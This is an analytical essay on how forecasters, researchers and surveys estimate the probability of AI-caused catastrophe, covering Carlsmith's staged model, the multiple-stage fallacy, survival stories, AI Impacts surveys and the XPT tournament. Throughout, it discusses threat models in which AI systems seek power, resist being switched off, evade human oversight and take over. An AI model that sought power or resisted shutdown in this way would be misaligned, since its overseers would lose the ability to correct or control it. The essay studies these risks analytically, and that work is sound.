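Thorstad's numbers are so extreme that they dominate the calculation, so the last column is a better guide to everyone else. In both columns, alignment difficulty matters more than timelines but accounts for no more than half of the disagreement. Disempowerment contributes as much or nearly as much. The question at that step is mainly whether people can regain control once powerful systems have started to cause serious damage, rather than how hard alignment is. The exact shares mean little, since the sample is only ten people, chosen because Open Philanthropy wanted to hear from them.

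Many of the reviewers' reasons concern warning shots, accidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Soares thought that few systems would be both capable of serious harm and weak enough for people to correct, and that the world would respond badly to any warnings it got. He therefore expected people to fail even if alignment turned out not to be especially hard. Kokotajlo could think of many ways that suitable warnings might never come. One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer, thought alignment was probably difficult but gave major failures only a 10% chance because warnings and corrections seemed likely to prevent them. Thorstad wanted a positive argument that AI systems with all sorts of goals would seek power, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

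A change of timeline alone would have changed most of these people's estimates only slightly. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's 85% probability of arrival and kept his other numbers, his estimate would have risen from 5.1% to 6.7%. Aschenbrenner gave APS systems only a 25% chance of existing by 2070, but in 2024, as Growiec and Prettner note, he gave 2027 as the date for transformative AI. If he had raised his earlier arrival probability to 95% and changed nothing else, his total would have risen by two bits, from 0.5% to 2%, which is still lower than Carlsmith's estimate.

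Agreement on a total can also hide disagreement about every part of it. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with a formula that allows two routes to doom. An AI takes over with goals that conflict with people's, or it takes over with good goals and later goes wrong in a way that nobody can correct:

- P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ that an initially aligned system can't be corrected. Setting all four to 50% gives a risk of 19%. Certain arrival, 30% each for takeover and misalignment, and 50% for p₄ give 20%. These numbers are invented, but two of Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer, did both arrive at 2% for different reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070, while the engineer was confident that they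 would and equally confident that people would avoid major failures. If they both learned that someone had built an APS system, then going by their stage estimates, Wallace's forecast would rise to 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares and Kokotajlo both suspected that multiplying the probabilities of separate stages had made Carlsmith's estimate too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure was much too low.

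Yudkowsky had already named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%.

One mistake is to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires three steps to go wrong, and there is a 50% chance that the world is badly prepared. Each step has an 80% chance of going wrong in a badly prepared world and a 20% chance in a well-prepared one. Judged separately, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is 26%, the average of 51.2% (0.8³) and 0.8% (0.2³), because one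 failure is evidence of bad preparation and so makes the next more likely. The mistake lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 1.3 bits.

People may also be reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% can't reach an overall probability above about 53% with six stages, or about 12% with twenty, whatever the evidence.

A chain leaves out every route to the same result that doesn't pass through all its stages. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his product as a lower bound, even for power-seeking AI alone. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, or build one out of curiosity when there was no strong incentive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about chains that run through a large AI disaster. If E is a permanent existential outcome and C is the disaster, then:

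- P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

A chain through C estimates only the first term. The second term includes the risk that people gradually lose control of their future, without any single disaster.

Carlsmith replied that not dividing a claim into steps can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen, and that some events do depend on many conditions. When critics pressed him, he doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would double to about 10%, a change of only about one bit in log-odds. He also expected most people who rejected his total to reject his credences in the premises, whatever they thought of multiplying them.

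Kokotajlo's review allows a rough test of this. His probabilities for the stages multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In log-odds, that estimate was 5.1 bits above Carlsmith's. About 3.8 of those bits come from his higher credences in the premises, and 1.3 from the difference between his product and his overall estimate. So the objection to multiplying matters, but in this case Carlsmith was right that most of the disagreement was about the premises.

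### Many routes to ruin

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's chain lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to lose control, which makes safety look like the default. He thinks it is more natural to list the things that must go right. In a separate post from 2022, he argued that researchers have to solve the technical problem, the organizations that build the AI have to use the solution, and the rest of the world has to be in a condition that lets them succeed. Failure at any of these points is enough for ruin, so there are several independent routes to it.

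If humanity has a 50% chance of meeting each of three requirements, its chance of survival is 12.5%, and at 90% each it is 73%. A list of requirements can therefore also support a low P(doom), if its author is optimistic enough about each item. Such a list is open to the same mistake as Carlsmith's chain, because a world competent enough to solve the technical problem is more likely to be competent at using the solution. In the earlier example with two kinds of world, accounting for this raises the chance of meeting all three requirements from 12.5% to 26%. Yudkowsky's fallacy can therefore make survival look too unlikely just as easily as doom.

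In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing for a related reason. He thinks it encourages readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. One cautious laboratory may keep its own system under control, but other developers can still build dangerous ones the following year. Lifland thinks the framing leads people to underestimate this problem. He estimated a 30% probability for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

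The choice between the two framings depends on whether one success is enough to make people safe for good. If it is, catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails, so we should multiply the probabilities of failure. We should multiply the probabilities of success instead if people have to succeed repeatedly or in several areas at once.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false. They identify four main ways this could happen, each with its own difficulty, and argue that any one of them would be enough.

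| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI | Progress is fast and attracts a great deal of money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Countries and companies are in a race that none of them can stop alone |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Their goals may conflict with ours over resources, or over our plans to control them |
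| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems | The more powerful the systems, the more reliable the safeguards must be |

They compare the stories to layers of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. To calculate P(doom), a forecaster multiplies the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed.

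If every layer has a 50% chance of working, P(doom) is 6.3%. To bring it below 1%, each of the four layers needs more than a 68% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists would have to be unreasonably confident in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk. It is debatable whether 68% per layer is unreasonable, but the figure has to hold even after the earlier layers have failed, which makes it a stronger claim than it sounds. For example, if a ban has collapsed because of a race between countries, it is harder to believe that the same countries will be patient about oversight.

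This model starts from survival but has the same form as Carlsmith's. Catastrophe requires every layer to fail, so all the warnings about multiplying stages apply. Soares would presumably reject the assumption that one layer is sufficient, because one developer's success at alignment does not prevent catastrophe if another developer fails.

Cappelen and colleagues also use an unusually long time frame, the next few thousand years. A technical plateau has to last for millennia, and it hardly matters whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2060, so their results can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. Besides extinction, they count a drastic and lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They leave out cases in which AI rules politically while people keep most of their personal freedom.

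The critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that puts the risk at 2.6% also multiplies survival stories. It gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that present methods make them safe by default, 70% that better methods work if those don't, 60% that people shut the technology down after a near miss, and 20% that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The two estimates of 70% together divide the risk by eleven. If the failure of present methods showed that alignment was hard, and the chance of success with better ones fell to 30%, the total risk would be 6%.

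Cappelen and colleagues hope that survival stories will shift the burden of proof. Critics of AI risk often call the stories of destruction speculative, but seldom say how they expect humanity to survive. There is some evidence that pessimists have to argue for more. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast and found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on 5.85 premises on average, more than optimistic or neutral ones. This count describes how guests argued, and a pessimist who expects to be doubted has reason to spell out steps that an optimist can leave out. An optimist therefore can't use it to show that the pessimistic case has more places to fail, because it doesn't measure how many things have to go wrong in the world.

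### Robins's eleven claims

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, shows in detail how one person turned such a list into a number. Liam Robins is a blogger who had taken part in a live debate with Liron Shapira, the host of a series called *Doom Debates*. Shapira lists eleven claims at which people get off the "doom train", and says that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins gave his probability for each:

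| Claim | Robins's probability, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks isn't coming by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% |
| People would identify and stop a misaligned AI | 20% |
| AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | None; he thought it repeated the previous claim |
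| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| Researchers can align superintelligence | 20% |
| If they do, we'll enjoy peace | 80% |
| A superintelligence that isn't aligned will spare us | 1% |
| Worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning | None; he thought it mostly irrelevant |

A flowchart turned these into 30.63%. Robins thought this was too high and lowered it with three "Bayes factors". He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom have all been wrong, 0.2 because superforecasters in one study gave an average of 0.12%, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't behave as if they were in danger. Multiplying 30.63% by all three gives 2.76%.

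However, Robins multiplied the probability by the Bayes factors, when he should have multiplied the odds. His starting odds were 0.44, so the three factors should have taken them to 0.040, or a probability of 3.8%. The error is about half a bit here, but it would grow with the starting estimate. One reader noticed that Robins's method could never give more than 9%, whatever he thought about the eleven claims. Multiplying the odds by the same factors would take someone from 99% to 90%.

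The factors also overlap, so Robins probably counted some of his evidence twice. Superforecasters already know that earlier predictions of doom failed and that AI companies are pressing ahead. Another reader pointed out that the study behind the 0.12% had recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. A group chosen for its scepticism can't show what superforecasters in general believe, yet Robins gave its forecast more weight than any other factor.

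In a follow-up about a year later, Robins gave his earlier figure as 3.38% and the estimate before adjustment as about 37.5%. The original post has 2.76% in both its title and its calculation. Both figures are consistent with the same three factors, since 37.5% multiplied by 0.09 is 3.38%. He seems to have revised his view of the claims at some point after June 2025 and kept the adjustments.

By the follow-up in 2026, his estimate had reached 17.42%. His views on the claims had changed only a little. He was less willing to believe that intelligence leads to goodness, because more capable systems had taken actions they admitted were wrong. He was more hopeful that people would identify and stop a misaligned AI (30%, up from 20%), because a series of alarming but limited accidents had got the attention of laboratories and governments. Overall, his estimate before adjustment rose from 37.5%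 to 42.22%.

Most of the increase came from the adjustments. Robins dropped the factor for failed predictions of doom, since most of those predictions hadn't come from leading scientists, and since nobody could have survived to record a correct one. He also dropped the factor for developers and officials. He now thought it naive to take their silence as reassurance, and in any case many developers had begun to warn publicly about the risk. He kept the superforecasters but used a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on his own estimate:

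- 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With the old adjustments, his new views on the claims would have raised his estimate only from 3.38% to 3.8%, or 0.2 bits. The change of method added another 2.4 bits. Most of the increase came from a change in how much he trusted other people, although he had also learned a good deal about AI in the meantime.

Robins noted that he could have combined the two numbers on a logarithmic scale. Averaging their log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%, about two bits lower. The superforecasters' figure was also for the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which is easier to bring about than extinction. Their probability of extinction should therefore be even lower, and further from his own.

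## Surveys of researchers

Robins relied on forecasters with good records. People also often cite the opinions of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed these researchers four times since 2016. The surveys cover thousands of people, while the numbers reported in the press come from a few dozen.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, from October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Each saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last column gives the medians as log-odds.

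| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Mean | Median | Median in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | −4.2 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | −3.2 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | −4.2 |

The question about control got the highest answers, which is odd because it describes a narrower event than the general question and should get a lower probability. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, since people could also use AI to kill each other on purpose. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which question. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

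The hundred-year deadline made little difference to the answers. The median stayed the same and the mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, which could be chance. Either respondents think nearly all of the risk falls within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

The same people also divided 100% among long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines will exist that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst outcome, with human extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This mean is about one bit lower in log-odds than the mean for the general extinction question, even though assuming that the machines exist should, if anything, raise the probability. Perhaps dividing up 100% made people think harder about the good outcomes. If a question's format can shift a group's average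 answer by one bit, it can probably also account for about one bit of the gap between two forecasters who answered different questions.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these respondents still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

### The median and the mean

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. In log-odds, the median rose by 1.1 bits and the mean by 0.2 bits.

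The median exaggerates the change because people answer in round numbers, so it tends to jump straight from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings together, which had 1,489 answers and a mean of 18.2%. The doubling of the median could therefore have come from a fairly small number of people moving from 5% to 10%.

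The mean was well above the median in both surveys, so the high answers must have been much further from the median, in percentage points, than the low ones. In 2023, half of the people who got the general question answered 5% or less. The overall mean was 16.2%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

According to Hanania, a quarter of respondents to the 2024 survey answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and three quarters answered 25% or less. Since the mean was 18.2%, the most worried quarter must have averaged at least 37%, and so contributed at least half of the mean. The mean doesn't distinguish convinced pessimists in that quarter from any who answered 50% because they had no idea.

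On the log-odds scale, the longer tail is at the low end. The quartiles are −6.6, −3.2 and −1.6 bits, so the lower quartile is 3.5 bits from the median and the upper quartile is only 1.6. The respondents who stand out on this scale are those who almost rule out doom, rather than those who expect it, as in percentages. The middle half of the respondents covers 5 bits, which is more than the 3.2 bits between 20% and 70%. Whatever the right probability is, at least a quarter of these researchers are therefore at least 2.5 bits away from it.

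The surveys also allow a rough check on how much timelines affect estimates of extinction risk. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2042. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 18.3%, an increase of less than 0.3 bits in log-odds. That question has no deadline, so an earlier arrival should affect the answer mainly by leaving less time for safety research. Respondents as a group apparently didn't think the lost time mattered much. The comparison is weak because only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, all from two conferences. It also can't show whether individuals with shorter timelines give higher probabilities of extinction.

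The 2023 survey also asked about the difficulty of alignment. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Of those who rated the problem, 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, and 21% thought it much harder. Another question listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not. Many researchers seem to agree with the pessimists that alignment is hard but to doubt that AI systems will seek power, the subject of most of Carlsmith's premises.

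### Who answered

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations for 2024. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of those responses after removing the ones from people it had invited by mistake.

A sample this size has little random error, but it can still have non-response bias if the people who answer differ from those who don't. If we know nothing about the 90% who didn't respond, the share of all invited researchers who would give an estimate of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

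A more realistic assumption is that worried researchers are twice as likely to respond as others. The odds of an answer of 10% or more are 51 to 49 among respondents, so they would be half that among everyone invited. That is a share of 34%, which would put the median for the whole group below 10%. If worried researchers were half as likely to respond, perhaps because they had tired of such surveys, the share would be 68%.

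Grace and colleagues took precautions against this. They kept the invitation vague about the survey's topic to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in AI risk, and they offered $50 or a donation to charity, which had clearly raised the response rate in a pilot. They also looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Such checks work best for things researchers can know about people who didn't respond, such as where they publish. They can't rule out that, among people with identical careers, worry about AI affected who responded. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. A response rate of 15% is indeed ordinary for a large survey of experts.

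Survey results also depend on who is invited. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent staff of the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Films and newspaper interviews over-represent them.

Non-response makes the average answer much less certain than the spread. Around 390 respondents in 2024 answered 25% or more, and a similar number answered 1% or less. Both groups publish at the field's leading venues, and they disagree regardless of what the non-respondents think.

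The survey can't show which group is right. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as anyone knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. The answers are also nearly two years old, so they don't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026.

### Which harms worry experts most

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys don't see each other's reasons, but in a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read what the others wrote, and can revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, business as usual and one in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective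 efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical efforts | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | 0.8 |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 1.4 |

These numbers are for much smaller events than P(doom) covers, though they look like high estimates of P(doom) with a short deadline. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. By Carlsmith's comparison, less damage than Hurricane Katrina caused would be enough. An expert could give 20% to a catastrophe of this kind and 0.1% to extinction without inconsistency.

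Saeri and colleagues note that the largest reductions may be partly due to high percentages having further to fall. Log-odds remove some of this effect. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and competition both fall by about ten percentage points, but competition falls by 1.4 bits and dangerous capabilities by 1.0. On average, experts seem to think that practical efforts would most reduce the risk from competition. This depends on what they imagined those efforts to be, which the instructions deliberately left open.

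The experts agreed least about which risks matter most. Asked to choose their top three, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% included centralization of power, and 22% included dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choice was only about twice as common as expected by chance. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity, possibly because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, while everyone chose from the whole list.

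The top five risks have nearly the same average severity, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. For dangerous capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe has a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 26%. This interval measures only how precisely the study estimated the average, so individual experts' estimates could be much further apart.

When the experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk, they reached consensus on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those in the middle of the scale. Part of this gap comes from the scale itself, because when the median is at one end, ratings can differ from it in only one direction. Still, the experts had read each other's reasoning by then, so misunderstandings are less likely to explain the remaining disagreements.

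### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their level of concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and around a hundred were PhD students. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

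Field measured experts' concern by their agreement with nine statements, not by probabilities. The statements came from an analysis of 42 interviews with AI researchers. Experts who agreed that AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the opposing view, AI is an uncontrollable agent, and advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Experts who held the tool view also tended to want AGI built sooner. Field defines AGI as AI that is better at science than the best human scientists.

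Many people hold parts of both views. For example, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

The tool view is closely related to alignment difficulty, since a tool without goals can't have the wrong ones. But it is also correlated with views on timelines. Field found that the 42% who thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about also tended to hold particular views on the other statements. Safety researchers were also more likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI. If the same people expect AI to arrive late and to be easy to control, it is hard to tell from a survey how much each belief affects their concern.

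Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 21% knew this term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Another term was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew about it, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

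Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That is possible, but the link is weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Self-selection could explain much of this link. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to become safety researchers and then learn the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They averaged 1.6 out of 5 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If being in this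 group has a correlation of just under 0.6 with knowing about instrumental convergence, the group alone could produce the whole correlation of −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone outside it.

Field's survey included an experiment that could have supported the explanation from ignorance. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Average concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the explanation from ignorance. The reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

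Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern among far more people. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities, so the link is probably real outside Field's small group of safety researchers. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more. Self-selection almost certainly explains part of the link. Ignorance may explain some of the rest, but measuring how much would require something like a long course with places assigned at random.

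Researchers who are more concerned about AI risk and those who are less concerned can each accuse the other side of ignorance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 respondents asked thought that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering concepts. Neither finding is much evidence of who is right, because someone can understand a field's concepts and still be wrong about its main claim.

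### What the arguments disagree about

*Why They Disagree* uses Lex Fridman Podcast episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 to study what people argue when they aren't answering a questionnaire. Language models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

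The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. For each contradictory pair, they searched for the premises on which the two arguments conflicted, and excluded any conflict that would disappear if a more basic one were resolved.

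| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. If disagreements were equally likely for every type of premise, the two columns would match. Guests disagreed about causes and forecasts far more often than they would in that case, and about current facts only half as often. Optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same facts about today's AI and want humanity to survive, but disagree about what will happen and why.

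LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are at least 26 bits apart, illustrate this. The models traced their disagreement to three questions. The first, a forecast, is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second, about causes, is whether many well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a failure. The third, classed as a matter of fact, is whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when a failure would be final. The first question is more about the speed of progress than its date, so two people could agree on when superintelligence will arrive and still answer the question differently.

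One objection is that people often leave their values unstated, so a transcript may not show that their values conflict. The language models tried to fill in missing premises of all types, and the speaker never stated 42% of the premises about values. This makes it less likely that the method overlooked values, but it also makes part of the result depend on what the models inferred. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. That check tested how well the models extracted arguments, which is an easier task than judging whether two strangers' arguments disagree about a cause or a forecast.

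The podcast's guests aren't a random sample of experts either, since the host chose them. Many of the paired speakers never debated each other, and might have settled some points if they had. A guest may also give the argument that is easiest to explain but hold the opinion for another reason. *Why They Disagree* makes no claim about why speakers argue as they do, or about whether their premises are true.

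The guests' arguments come closer to matching timelines and alignment difficulty than the five types do. The most common optimistic arguments were that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which ten guests argued, and that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. On the pessimistic side, twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Another common pessimistic argument was that technology would outpace human oversight.

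This is close to Field's division between tools and agents, though it comes from different people and a different method. It suggests that views on alignment difficulty are an important part of the disagreement, but we can't tell from it how large a part they are. The causal type includes claims about which drives an AI will have and about whether people could recover from a failure. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about both, and someone can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other.

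## A forecasting tournament and what its early results can show

In June 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, began paying people to answer others who disagreed with them, which few of the podcast's guests ever had to do. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, had 169 participants and lasted about four months. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that the organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold particular views about the long run.

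### Participants, stages and payments

About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within two years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so the two figures are evidently swapped. Only 29 AI experts answered that question.

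The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

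The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the two groups worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

An ordinary tournament pays people for accurate forecasts, which doesn't work when the answer won't be known until 2100 or when nobody would survive to be paid. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) recommends also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. In one method, reciprocal scoring, two panels of good forecasters can't communicate, and the organizers pay each panel for coming close to the other's median answer. Each panel knows that the other has the same evidence and the same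 task, so its best guess at the other's median is the answer that careful reasoning would lead to. In a randomized experiment, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored with the ordinary Brier score.

The scheme can also reward people for predicting a shared mistake. Someone who believes extinction is 30% likely, but expects everyone else to write 1%, earns most by predicting 1%. XPT participants therefore had to give both their own probability and a prediction of other people's. The organizers offered bonuses to those who predicted others well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

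The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They might have predicted well because their own opinions were typical rather than because their judgement was better. If people assume that others think much as they do, anyone with a typical opinion will predict others well, whether or not that opinion is right. Most participants gave low probabilities of extinction, so those who gave high ones would have predicted others badly even if they understood AI best.

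### Three deadlines

These are the median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI, with the gap between the groups measured in two ways:

| Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 7.6 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Véliz found the 0.38% figure the most credible. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports both figures for 2100. But in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director at one point gives the AI figures as 6% and 1%, which are the medians for extinction from any cause.

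The groups disagree most about 2100 and hardly at all about 2030 when the gap is measured in percentage points, but the order reverses when it is measured in bits. Superforecasters would need over twice as much evidence to reach the experts' forecast for 2030 as to reach the experts' forecast for 2100.

Different timelines can produce this pattern. Extinction by 2030 would require highly capable AI to arrive unusually early, and a small difference between two forecasters' central estimates of the arrival date can make a large relative difference to the probability they give such an early arrival. Suppose two forecasters in 2022 both give a 4% chance of extinction soon after such AI arrives. Their uncertainty about the arrival date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, centred on 2060 for one and 2075 for the other. Their forecasts of extinction by 2030 are then about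 0.09% and 0.005%, or 4.1 bits apart, but their forecasts for 2100 are 4.0% and 3.8%, less than a tenth of a bit apart.

One tournament question helps to measure this. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median probability was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among experts. If AI could cause extinction by 2030 only if AGI existed by then, this ninefold difference would account for a little over 3 of the 7.6 bits. The remaining four and a half would come from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for AGI gives the chance of extinction by 2030 if AGI arrives by then, which is 1 in 10,000 for superforecasters and about 1 in 450 for experts. These are ratios of medians, so it is possible that no participant believed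 either figure.

Some of this second difference may also come from disagreement about speed. An AGI built in 2029 would have only a year or so to cause extinction before the deadline. Someone who expects technology to change the world gradually could think extinction that soon is almost impossible and still consider AGI quite dangerous over fifty years.

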